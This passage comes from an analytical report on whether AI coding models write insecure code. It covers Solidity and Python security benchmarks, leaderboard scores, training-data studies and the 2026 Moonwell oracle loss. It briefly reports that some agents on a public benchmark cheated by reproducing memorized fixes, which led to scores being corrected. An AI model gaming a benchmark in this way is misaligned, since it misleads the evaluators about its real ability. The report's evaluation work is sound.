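SolBench leaves out functions that rely on data stored on the blockchain, such as the owner's address, because the researchers' test environment couldn't handle them. This filtering removed about 90% of the functions in most categories of contract. Chen and colleagues point out that the cut was similar across categories and conclude that SolBench is still representative. That conclusion is reasonable for the mix of games, tokens and marketplaces, but not for the mix of functions. Without owner-only functions, a benchmark can't show whether models include access checks. Reentrancy also tends to involve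 stored data, usually a balance.

SolBench also treats the original function as correct, so it can fail a model for fixing a vulnerability. If the original were BeautyChain's batchTransfer, a model that copied the unsafe multiplication would pass. Adding an overflow check would make the model fail if the fuzzer tried a large enough amount, because its version would then behave differently from the original.

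In *SolContractEval*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) set models the harder task of filling in every function of a contract at once. They took 124 contracts from Ethereum and replayed each one's first 1,000 transactions on the model's version. To pass, the new contract had to match the original throughout, including which transactions failed and what data it stored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a Pass@1 of 40.65%. When it wrote the functions one at a time, with the rest of the original contract in place, 65.85% of the contracts passed in full. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of keeping functions consistent with each other.

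They give no security score, but one of the errors they describe is close to a security flaw. A function was supposed to run once and issue 66 tokens to the contract's creator, but the model left out the check on whether it had already run. The omission resembles the mistake in Parity's initWallet, although only the owner could have exploited it.

Replaying transactions can miss a flaw like BeautyChain's, since a faithful copy of that contract would have passed a replay of its first thousand transactions. SolContractEval also seems to give the model many of the access checks. It supplies the function headers, and in the examples that Ye and colleagues print, the header already contains the word that restricts the function to the owner or administrator.

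### Running exploits against working code

Benchmarks for other programming languages have run functional and security tests on the same program, so they can report the share of solutions that both work and resist the tested attacks. SolEval reports its functional and security figures separately, so readers can't calculate that share from them.

*BAXBENCH* (2025) covers backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It has 392 tasks, made up of 28 scenarios that a model must build in each of 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark runs functional tests on each finished program, then attacks it with exploits written by security experts. This avoids false alarms, the main problem with Slither's warnings, because a successful attack on a running program demonstrates a real vulnerability.

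*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether AI repeats human mistakes. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI and accepting the code with little review.) In each of the 186 tasks in its benchmark, SusVibes, an AI agent has to add a feature to a real Python project. A human programmer originally wrote each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed.

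To build a task, the researchers took the version of the project from before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature and had an AI agent write a request for it that didn't mention security. They used the project's existing tests to check whether the code worked and the tests that came with the fix to check whether it was secure. They kept a task only if the vulnerable human version passed the functional tests and failed the security ones, and the fixed version passed both. People also reviewed the security tests and rewrote any that only one particular solution could pass.

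The best coding results came from Claude 4 Sonnet running in the SWE-agent framework. Its solutions worked on 57.0% of the tasks, but they both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests.

That doesn't mean that four-fifths of its code in general is insecure, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human had already got wrong, much as Do and colleagues based their prompts on vulnerable contracts. The score also can't be used as a comparison with human programmers, since the original human versions failed the security tests by design. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, is designed to make such comparisons fairer, with 105 tasks in C and C++ that recreate the situations in which people introduced vulnerabilities.

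Zhao and colleagues compared their four models only on tasks that all four had solved, which corrects for the problem that makes SolEval's smallest model look safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest coder, still looked the most secure, at 30.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 18.3%. The comparison is small, though, because Gemini never solved more than 37 tasks in any framework, and the tasks that all four models solved must have been fewer still.

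Warning the model about vulnerabilities helped surprisingly little. When the prompt named the type of weakness to avoid, Claude's score for working, secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks. When Claude first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, the score was 14.5%, but the share of solutions that worked fell from 57% to 50%.

### Scores in 2026

Endor Labs has tested newer agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes for its public leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The company sells security tools for AI-written code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such code is unsafe. The last column below is the fourth column divided by the third.

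| Date (2026) | Agent and model | Work | Work and are secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| March | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
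| November | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had identical functional scores when run in the same agent, but GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as many secure solutions. This is some of the most direct evidence that security tests reveal differences that functional tests miss.

Newer models are clearly better at this than the ones Zhao and colleagues tested, but more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still failed the security tests. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each. Finding them would have cost roughly $7,800 in human review, because a reviewer can't tell which fixes are secure without reading them all.

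The month-to-month changes are less reliable than they look in the table. Endor Labs suggests allowing two or three percentage points either way. Scores also depend on the software around the model. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5 scored 29% for working, secure solutions in Cursor and 19% in Claude Code. Endor Labs also corrected some earlier scores after finding marking errors and cases of cheating it had missed.

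Much of that cheating consists of reproducing memorized fixes. The projects and their fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on both. Signs of this include long comments copied word for word from the real fix. Endor Labs later stopped counting some tasks towards the scores and used them only to detect memorized answers. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Endor Labs removed 63 solutions from the November result for this reason. Those removals probably explain most of the drop in the functional score from Fable 5.1, and they make the 57% in the last row hard to interpret.

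When a model recalls solutions from its training data, the benchmark doesn't reliably measure how it would handle a new problem. Such recall is also some of the best evidence that models learn human fixes as well as human mistakes.

### Copying from nearby code

Models can also pick up flaws from existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) tested agents in projects where that code was either secure or insecure. On 96 tasks to build a new backend next to existing ones, insecure existing code reduced the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4% on average. On 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to complete code critical to memory safety, the average gap was 35.4%.

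This is closer to an experiment on inheritance than anything in the Solidity studies, because it varies the human code and observes the effect. But it varies the code in front of the agent, not the training data, so it only partly supports the origin claim. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. In 69.9% of cases they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced, just as The DAO's programmers had known about reentrancy.

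An instruction to be careful about security weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Vechev didn't test Solidity, but Solidity projects also reuse a lot of code. Chen and colleagues extracted 2.6 million functions from deployed contracts to build SolBench and found that almost 87% were duplicates.

### Applications that people already use

Benchmarks consist of tasks that researchers chose, so their scores don't show how often flaws reach the public. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code, and audited a random sample of 200 live web applications. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the audited applications and 1,186 in total, about two-thirds of which they rated critical or high severity.

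Their method shows how much checking a raw list of warnings needs. Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125. Another AI agent then tried to confirm each one with a harmless probe of the live application, and two of the researchers reviewed those it confirmed. Just over half of the 2,125 passed both checks. The study by Do and colleagues stopped at the equivalent of the initial, unchecked reports.

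Broken access control was among the most common serious problems. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information this way. As with the Parity wallet, the site's intended users could presumably use it without noticing anything wrong.

Deng and colleagues didn't audit comparable applications by human programmers, so the 91% can't support the comparison claim. Human-written web applications have plenty of vulnerabilities too. The figure also concerns websites, which their owners can usually patch. It is still stronger evidence for the occurrence claim than a count of Slither findings, because people checked the flaws and the applications were in use.

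### How far functional tests can go

Functional tests can still encode security requirements, as the stranger's test of the marketplace fee does. The security tests in SusVibes are also ordinary tests that a project's maintainers wrote when they fixed a flaw.

A security score also means little without a functional one. Zhao and colleagues count only working solutions as secure because code that doesn't implement any meaningful feature is always secure. Functional errors themselves cause some losses, probably including Solv's. A test of the price could have caught the error behind a 2026 loss at Moonwell, a lending platform.

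Functional tests can miss vulnerabilities because attackers don't restrict themselves to the inputs in the specification. All 186 vulnerable human versions in SusVibes passed their functional tests, which averaged 67 per task. This doesn't show how often functional tests catch vulnerabilities, because Zhao and colleagues excluded any that the existing tests had caught. The maintainers didn't add tests that would have caught the flaws until they fixed them. Functional tests can check a security requirement only if somebody has thought of it. Exploit tests have the same limitation, but the people who write them at least start from a list of past failures.

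Fuzz tests supply inputs that nobody listed, but they still need a rule for recognising a bad result, and the obvious rules miss some flaws. One SusVibes task involved the password-checking function in Django, a popular framework for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the correct version runs a dummy password check so that every reply takes about the same time. Claude's version rejected the login immediately, so an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. Both versions correctly accept or reject every login attempt, so a fuzz test that compared only their answers would miss the difference.

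## AI-written and human-written code for the same tasks: SolAgent, 2026

A count of the flaws in AI-written code means little without a human baseline. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) illustrates this with two earlier findings. Copilot wrote vulnerable code about 40% of the time in one study, while an industry report found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 human codebases. The comparison isn't fair, though, because a codebase is far larger than the short programs in the Copilot study.

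Goel and colleagues compared their 9,000 AI-written contracts with human-written originals, scoring how closely each contract followed a description rather than how safe it was. The AI versions averaged 81.5 out of 100 and the originals 73.3. The scoring favoured the AI versions because the model that wrote them also graded them and gave credit for using names from the description. In a sample of 300, only 40.7% of the originals compiled, probably because many were written for versions of Solidity older than the study's compiler.

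In *SolAgent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write new versions of 81 files from open-source projects, then ran Slither on both the new versions and the originals. When they simply prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 for the code, the models' files had fewer findings than the human ones, but fewer than half of the models' files compiled.

### Findings in the same files

The files come from SolEval, where models wrote one function at a time. Chen and colleagues instead had each system write a whole file from descriptions of its functions, and checked the results with 1,188 tests. They counted Slither's high-, medium- and low-severity findings, and compared only the files for which the AI version compiled.

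They also built their own system, SolAgent. One AI agent writes the code and another revises it, using warnings from Slither and error reports from Forge, a tool that compiles Solidity and runs tests. The system goes through up to 50 rounds of revision and keeps the best version.

| Set-up | Files compared | Findings, human originals | Findings, AI versions | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
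| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct prompt | 32 | 66 | 56 | 25.59% |
| GPT-5.1, direct prompt | 33 | 63 | 36 | 18.27% |
| GPT-5-mini, direct prompt | 26 | 49 | 21 | 14.06% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 26 | 30 | 10.02% |
| Qwen-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 47 | 55 | 28.37% |
| SolAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 293 | 247 | 64.39% |
| SolAgent with GPT-5-mini | 73 | 259 | 156 | 56.65% |
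| SolAgent with GPT-5.1 | 74 | 242 | 182 | 54.71% |

When prompted directly, Claude produced code with 15% fewer findings than the human code. Its code had 15% more findings than the human code when it was run in Copilot, and 17% more in Qwen-Agent, a general-purpose agent framework. The result therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

The comparison also gives only totals, so a lower total for the AI versions could mean less reentrancy, fewer missing access checks or less overflow than in the originals, or only fewer minor warnings.

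The human-written code is also unusual, since it includes closely reviewed code from OpenZeppelin and similar organisations. Some of its extra Slither findings may reflect good judgement rather than real flaws, because an expert who knows that a warning is harmless may leave the code as it is.

### Which files compiled, and what they left out

Claude's 32 compiled files were probably among the easier ones. The human originals of those files had about two findings each, while the originals of SolAgent's 77 files had nearly four each. If the 77 include all 32, the other 45 originals had about five each. The direct-prompting comparison therefore leaves out most of the files in which human programmers had the most findings, and how Claude would have done on them is unknown.

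Difficulty isn't the only reason code fails to compile, however. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* describes a "compilation gap", in which code with correct logic fails to compile because a dependency is missing or incompatible. Some of the excluded files may have needed only a small correction.

A smaller trial by Chen and colleagues shows how much the vulnerability rate can depend on which contracts are counted. They had GPT-5.1 write 50 contracts, of which 23 compiled, and reported vulnerabilities in 20%. That appears to be a share of all 50, since 20% of 23 is not a whole number. Slither therefore flagged ten contracts, or about 43% of those it could examine.

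Missing features could also explain some of the AI's advantage, but the low pass rates in the table exaggerate this problem because every test of a file that doesn't compile counts as a failure. With a direct prompt, the files that compiled passed an average of 77% of their tests for Claude, 68% for GPT-5-mini and 66% for GPT-5.1. The two GPT models also had much larger reductions in findings than Claude, as one would expect if they had left out more features, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

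Chen and colleagues acknowledge that failed tests make the directly prompted models look safer than they are. The same applies to SolAgent. With Claude, SolAgent passed an average of 78% of the tests for each file that compiled, hardly more than Claude alone, although SolAgent's 77 files were probably harder. A comparison limited to files that passed all their tests would be much more informative.

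The results also depended on the descriptions the agents were given. In one variant of SolAgent, which used shortened descriptions, Claude's files had 293 findings against 232 for the human-written originals, and GPT-5.1's had 228 against 182. Both models went from having fewer findings than the originals to having about 25% more, while GPT-5-mini still had 37% fewer. The full descriptions were written after the original code and may reflect some of its programmers' decisions.

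### Slither as guide and judge

SolAgent revised its code in response to Slither's warnings, and Chen and colleagues then used Slither to measure its security. A revision that removes a warning may fix a flaw, or it may only rearrange harmless code. The original programmers weren't necessarily trying to reduce Slither's warnings.

Goel and colleagues give a rough idea of how large this effect can be. The language model that audited their contracts counted an average of 2.8 issues per contract before revision and 0.7 after, a 75% drop. Slither, which was not used in the revisions, showed a drop of only 44%. The two tools check for somewhat different things, but much of the gap may well come from using the same model to advise on the revisions and to evaluate them.

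A better check for SolAgent is to compare the code Claude wrote with and without Slither's warnings. On the 73 files that compiled both ways, Slither's findings in Claude's code rose from 236 to 273 when the warnings were withheld. The human originals of all 77 files had 293 findings, so without the warnings Claude's code could have had at most 20 fewer than the human code on those 73. Most of Claude's advantage over the human programmers probably came from Slither, the same tool that counted the findings.

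Slither's warnings made little difference to the other two models. Without them, GPT-5.1's findings rose from 122 to 127 and GPT-5-mini's fell from 125 to 117. Their advantage over the original programmers must therefore come from something else, such as simpler code or missing features. The warnings had a more consistent benefit when Chen and colleagues counted only the round with the fewest findings for each file. By that measure, withholding the warnings raised the count by 24% to 35% for all three models. That analysis relies even more on Slither, because it also uses Slither to choose which version to count.

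The functional score has a similar problem. Forge reported which tests had failed, and the same tests produced the final score of 64.39%. Without Forge's reports, Claude passed 26.18%, almost the same as with a direct prompt. SolAgent is therefore good at repairing code when the tests already exist, but its score doesn't show how the code would do on tests that weren't used to repair it.

### The claimThrone example

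To show that SolAgent fixes real vulnerabilities, Chen and colleagues print a function called claimThrone from a game in which players pay to become king. When a new player claims the throne, the contract sends that player's payment to the old king. Another AI system's version pays the old king before recording the new one, while SolAgent's version records the new king first.

The first version has the same order of steps as the vault in the reentrancy example. Chen and colleagues write that a malicious king could drain the contract by calling claimThrone repeatedly while receiving the payment. But each call sends out only the ether that came in with it.

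Suppose the contract already holds 20 ether for some other reason, and a challenger pays 3. The contract now has 23, sends 3 to the old king and is back to 20. The old king's code immediately calls claimThrone with those 3 ether. The contract still lists the old king as king, so it sends the 3 back. However often this happens, the contract ends up with 20 ether and the old king with 3. In the vault, by contrast, each repeated call paid out 10 ether that belonged to other depositors.

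The faulty order could still corrupt the game's records. If the old king pays 5 ether during the callback, that inner call finishes first and records a prize of 5. The challenger's original call then finishes and overwrites the 5 with 3. The old king has already got the 5 ether back, so this isn't theft, but it could become more serious if another function relied on the record.

SolAgent's order is better, and a reviewer would be right to ask for it. But this example shows only that the system removed a risky pattern, not that it prevented a loss. The contract may also still have a different problem. If it requires each payment to succeed, a king whose code rejects payment can keep the throne forever, even if the record is updated earlier. An exploit test that compared the contract's balance before and after the callback would have shown whether the bad order actually allowed a drain.

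### What remained in SmartCoder-R1's output

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*, tried to build safety into the model itself. They further trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small coding model, on 186,397 human-written Ethereum contracts and some general material. They then trained it on 7,998 worked examples in which reasoning about security comes before the code. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for setting out its reasoning and for writing code that compiled and passed automated security checks. They called the result SmartCoder-R1.

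The SolAgent paper tests SolAgent on 756 functions from 289 real contracts and reports how many of SolAgent's functions both worked and had no known vulnerability. SolEval does not report this combined figure.

| Model | Worked | Worked and had no known vulnerability | Secure share of working functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCoder-R1 | 53.84% | 50.53% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.66% | 34.66% | 68% |
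| GPT-4.1 | 52.91% | 30.29% | 57% |

SmartCoder-R1 and GPT-4.1 are nearly equal on functional tests but differ clearly on security, although SmartCoder-R1's training gave it an advantage by rewarding it for passing similar checks. Yu and colleagues scanned the code with Slither and had experts review a sample of 100 pieces, starting with those that had the most severe warnings.

The familiar weaknesses remained even after this training. The researchers listed 147 issues in SmartCoder-R1's output, of which 48 (32.65%) were reentrancy, 18 (12.24%) were missing access control and 13 (8.84%) were integer overflow or underflow. Together these make up just over half of the issues. The percentages are shares of the issues, and at most about 6% of the 756 functions had a reentrancy issue.

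Some of the 147 may be false alarms. The paper reports that they occurred in 83 functions, but its vulnerability rate of 8.60% of compiled code implies only about 57. The list of 147 may date from before the experts rejected some of Slither's warnings.

The test functions came from contracts for 53 versions of Solidity, some of which probably predate the compiler's overflow check. A model that adds a function to one of those older contracts has to include its own overflow protection, which makes the overflows less surprising.

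Yu and colleagues used the human original of each of the 756 functions to write the functional tests, but they don't report a vulnerability rate for those originals. The study therefore supports the claim that these vulnerabilities occur in AI-written code, but not a comparison with human-written code.

The paper also gives SmartCoder-R1 too much credit in one example. In a function for giving up ownership of a contract, SmartCoder-R1 logs an event before changing the owner, while DeepSeek-R1 changes the owner first. The paper presents SmartCoder-R1's order as protection against reentrancy. But logging an event doesn't call another contract, so a function that only logs an event and changes the owner isn't vulnerable to reentrancy in either order.

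### Do the flaws come from training data?

Asare and colleagues tested whether Copilot repeated known human mistakes. They took 153 cases in which a C or C++ programmer had introduced a vulnerability, cut off the file just before the flawed code, and asked Copilot to continue. It repeated the vulnerability in 51 cases (33%), wrote the programmers' later fix in 39 (25%), and produced something else in 63.

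The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. That result was almost inevitable because they had chosen only cases in which a human had introduced a vulnerability. A second programmer might also have avoided many of these mistakes. The researchers did not check whether Copilot had introduced other vulnerabilities.

The repeated flaws could have come from Copilot's training data, but Asare and colleagues found no definitive evidence of memorisation. Copilot wrote the fix more often for newer vulnerabilities, in 41% of cases from 2019 compared with 16% from 2017, while the share of repeated flaws stayed at about a third. These results are now mainly of historical interest because Copilot runs on much newer models. Zhao and colleagues built a more recent test of the same kind from human mistakes in Python.

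Exact copies of known bugs suggest more strongly that models repeat human mistakes. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to 546 known bugs in Java projects. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the original bug, and for GPT-4o 83% were.

This is some of the better evidence that models reproduce particular human errors, but the models may not have memorized them. The researchers compared only the first line each model wrote, and there may be few natural ways to write a short line. Preceding code that led a programmer to use the wrong variable might lead a model to do the same without any memory of the original. Most of these errors were also ordinary bugs, not security flaws.

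Changing the training data is a stronger test. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) did this in Python. The researchers trained one model on more than 4.4 million functions, of which 4.98% had problems with security, maintainability or coding practice, then trained a second model without those functions. Both models wrote the same 551,000 functions. The researchers concluded that high-quality training data is important, but their definition of poor quality was broad, so the result isn't specific to vulnerabilities.

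Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, focused on security but ran a much smaller test. They trained one model on a full set of functions and another on the same set without the 6% that a static analyser had flagged. Most of the answers to their five prompts were unusable, and they call the evidence weak. The clearest difference came from a request to look up a user in a database. The model trained on the full set put the username directly into the database command, which can let an attacker insert commands, while the other model used a safer placeholder.

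Storhaug, Li and Hu trained GPT-J, an older open model, on 186,397 real Solidity contracts for *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding* (2023). They gave it the opening code of 176 vulnerable contracts, up to the flawed line, and more than 70% of its completions were insecure. They had expected this because real contracts contain vulnerabilities, but they had no model trained on cleaner contracts to compare it with.

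To reduce vulnerabilities in the model's code, they trained it on a further 941 vulnerable contracts with the flawed lines labelled, then blocked it from producing those labels. The model avoided 67% of the vulnerable code it would otherwise have written. Training on more flawed contracts therefore made its output safer, because the model had learned to recognise the flaws.

Yu and colleagues trained SmartCoder-R1 on the same 186,397 contracts, and also trained versions without them. The table compares these versions. "Vulnerable" means the share of compiled code with a known vulnerability.

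| Other training | Compiled, without the contracts | Compiled, with them | Vulnerable, without the contracts | Vulnerable, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 80.82% | 84.26% | 19.80% | 18.68% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.60% | 67.86% | 9.68% | 27.10% |
| Both | 85.05% | 87.70% | 14.15% | 8.60% |

Adding human contracts to the training lowered the vulnerability rate in two of three comparisons, most clearly when the model had also had both kinds of security training. The rate rose in the third, but the version without the contracts produced so little compilable code that its low rate means very little. If models mainly learned flaws from human contracts, the rate should have risen in all three. The model may have learned safe habits from the contracts as well as unsafe ones, or simply a better command of Solidity.

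This is also an imperfect test of the origin claim. The researchers added or removed all the contracts together, along with 100,000 pieces of other material, and didn't try removing only the flawed contracts. The underlying Qwen model had probably also seen some Solidity before the experiment, though perhaps not much. Ye and colleagues note that Solidity makes up 0.01% of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models, in which JavaScript and Python are far more common. This makes it more plausible that some flaws come from patterns learned from other languages.

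## Moonwell, 2026, a loss after an AI co-authored change

On 15 February 2026 Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, switched on a price oracle that valued a $2,200 token at $1.12. The mistake left it with about $1.78 million in bad debt, or loans unlikely to be repaid. Some of the commits behind the change named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and commentators soon blamed "vibe coding". The published evidence shows that a Moonwell developer used Claude on the change, but not that Claude wrote the faulty part. The error wasn't reentrancy, a missing access check or unchecked arithmetic, and a simple test of the price would have caught it.

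### A ratio mistaken for a price

Moonwell's borrowers deposit one token as collateral and borrow other tokens worth less than the deposit. If the reported value of the collateral falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return, valued at the reported price. This is called liquidation. It normally protects lenders, and bots compete to do it first.

The mispriced token was cbETH. It represents ether that its holders have "staked", or locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. The rewards build up inside the token, so by February one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. Converting that to dollars takes one multiplication. With ether at about $1,964, the price that these figures imply:

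$$1.12\ \frac{\text{ETH}}{\text{cbETH}} \times 1{,}964\ \frac{\text{USD}}{\text{ETH}} \approx 2{,}200\ \frac{\text{USD}}{\text{cbETH}}$$

The oracle used only the exchange rate between cbETH and ether, according to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. It reported 1.12, which the lending contracts treated as a price in dollars.

The oracle went live at 18:01 UTC, when the network executed governance proposal MIP-X43. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the proposal was a routine upgrade meant to let the platform capture some of the profit that others make from price updates. Bots began liquidating loans in the same block.

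Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. The oracle now valued the deposit at $11.20. Ignoring the usual bonus for liquidators, a bot could repay $11.20 of the loan and take all 10 cbETH. With no collateral left to recover, the borrower would have little reason to repay the remaining $9,988.80. Across the platform, liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. At the oracle's price, it would have cost them about $1,228.

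Other users took advantage of the false price by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH. Rekt describes them as a smaller group, but they may have caused more than half of the bad debt. Unpaid cbETH loans made up about $1.03 million of the total, and borrowers who had put up cbETH as collateral had little reason to borrow more of it. Those loans came to roughly 470 cbETH, which was worth $526 at the false price of $1.12 each.

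### Four minutes to notice, five days to fix

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the false price within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit almost to zero. That stopped new loans of cbETH, but liquidations continued because Moonwell could correct the oracle only after a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days.

Such a delay gives people time to stop a hostile change, which nobody could do at Wasabi Protocol, but here it also held up an urgent repair. An emergency power limited to pausing liquidations might have reduced the damage without giving anyone control of the prices.

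According to a summary carried by the exchange MEXC, Moonwell's recovery proposal put the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. At $2,200 each, 1,096 cbETH were worth less than that, even before subtracting the loans the borrowers kept, so the proposal must have used a different price or counted other losses. The proposal offered $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months, partly from the same kind of revenue that MIP-X43 was supposed to raise. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported that the plan still needed several votes. In late August, according to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*, repayment for cbETH suppliers was still unresolved, and some who had never faced liquidation still couldn't withdraw.

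### What the co-author line proves

The change reached Moonwell's public code as pull request 578. Protos reported that a core contributor called anajuliabit submitted it. The line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6" is good evidence that the contributor used Claude, but it applies to a whole commit and doesn't show who wrote each part, chose the price source or approved the result.

According to Rekt, Claude's commits corrected a check on integer values, avoided deploying the same oracle twice, removed an unused import and made a test confirm that the oracle's answer was greater than zero. This list doesn't include the missing multiplication, yet Rekt later says in the same article, "The AI made the error." The list deserves more weight than the accusation because it is more specific, although it may be incomplete.

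*AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, says that Claude co-authored the faulty oracle code. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Anyone counting AI-caused losses from such a database would probably include this one without knowing how weak the evidence is.

The fault may have been a setting that pointed to the wrong source of prices, rather than a badly written formula. Moonwell called it a "misconfiguration", and Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, who later gave the pull request to Claude, asked it which oracle address was incorrect. The contributor could have chosen that setting, accepted it from Claude or copied it from an older file, and the co-author line would look the same in each case. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the commit that introduced the setting and, ideally, the contributor's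 conversation with Claude.

The case that Claude missed the error is stronger. If Rekt's list is right, Claude worked on a test of the oracle's answer and required only that it be positive, so $1.12 would pass. Other reviewers also missed the error. GitHub's Copilot examined all four changed files and left four comments, human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the governance vote favoured it.

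Ohtamaa's experiment is weak evidence of whether Claude would have found the error in an ordinary review. He told Claude in the prompt that an oracle address was wrong and that the error affected the ether rate, which is much more than the original reviewers knew.

Pashov, a smart contract auditor, made the charge of vibe coding. ForkLog reported that he linked the loss to Claude Opus 4.6. He added at the time that the "human behind AI decides and reviews the code". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he later softened his criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. He still faulted Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough.

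Pashov's later view fits the evidence better, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the loss. Patrick Collins of the security company Cyfrin argued that AI is "really good at convincing you that your code is good", which could make reviewers less careful. The volume of changes could have had a similar effect. Observers noted that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits in the previous week. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is supported by direct evidence in this case. Parity's flaw also got past human review in 2017, without AI involvement.

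### Moonwell's other pricing failures

Moonwell had two costly pricing failures in the autumn of 2025, before this loss, and another in August 2026. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) lists all four.

| Date | What went wrong | Bad debt or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Oracle prices differed from exchange prices during a market crash | $1.7 million |
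| 4 November 2025 | An oracle valued one wrsETH, another token based on staked ether, at about 1.65 million ether | $3.7 million |
| 15 February 2026 | An oracle reported cbETH's price in ether as if it were in dollars | $1.78 million |
| 27 August 2026 | An attacker drove up the market price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, and borrowed against it | $8.7 million |

Rekt appears to be wrong that the same missing multiplication caused two of the first three failures. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* attributes the November loss to a false value from the oracle itself, which an attacker exploited within 30 seconds. That value was also far too high, whereas failing to multiply by the price of ether makes a token's price far too low.

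None of these accounts connects the other three failures to AI-written code. Moonwell therefore lost much more in pricing failures with no known AI involvement than in the one where a developer had used Claude. Those larger losses make it harder to argue that Moonwell's pricing was safe until a developer used AI, but they aren't a baseline for human-written code, because the faults were different and most weren't in newly written code.

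The February error is also the only one of the four that a test before launch would clearly have caught. The November oracle presumably gave sensible prices until the Balancer theft disrupted the market for the token, so only a check that kept running after launch could have rejected its later price. In August, even a continuous comparison with the market might have failed, because the attacker had moved the market price. Harrison reports that the attacker spent $7 million moving the price and lost an estimated $3.8 million of it when selling the tokens afterwards. If those figures are right, the attacker still made a profit of nearly $5 million.

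### Outside the three classes

The February loss fits none of the three exploit classes. It wasn't reentrancy, because no recipient called back before Moonwell had updated its records. Nobody called a function without permission, since the liquidators used functions that Moonwell deliberately leaves open to everyone. No number exceeded the range of its type either. Solidity's overflow check tests only that range, and it accepts 1.12 dollars and 1.12 ether alike because the compiler has no information about units.

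Several categories in OWASP's 2026 list come closer to describing this flaw. "Price oracle manipulation" fits only in part, because the flaw involved an oracle but nobody manipulated it. "Arithmetic errors" covers scaling mistakes, and treating an amount in ether as an amount in dollars is arguably one. "Business logic" also fits, because each part of the system worked as its code specified while the platform as a whole gave away collateral. A study that counted only reentrancy, access control and overflow would record no flaw in this case.

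Exploit tests for those three classes would also have missed the pricing error. An unauthorized attempt to change the oracle should have failed, a reentrant callback would have gained nothing, and a very large input would have triggered the compiler's overflow check. The price was wrong even without an attack, so a customer who deposited one cbETH and checked its value would have seen $1.12 instead of $2,200.

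Moonwell had tests, but Ohtamaa, quoted by Protos, objected that "there was no test case for price sanity." The next table shows how three possible tests would have handled the faulty oracle.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The oracle's price is greater than zero | Pass |
| Loan limits are correct when a stand-in oracle reports $2,200 | Pass |
| The real oracle's price is within 10% of the market price | Fail |

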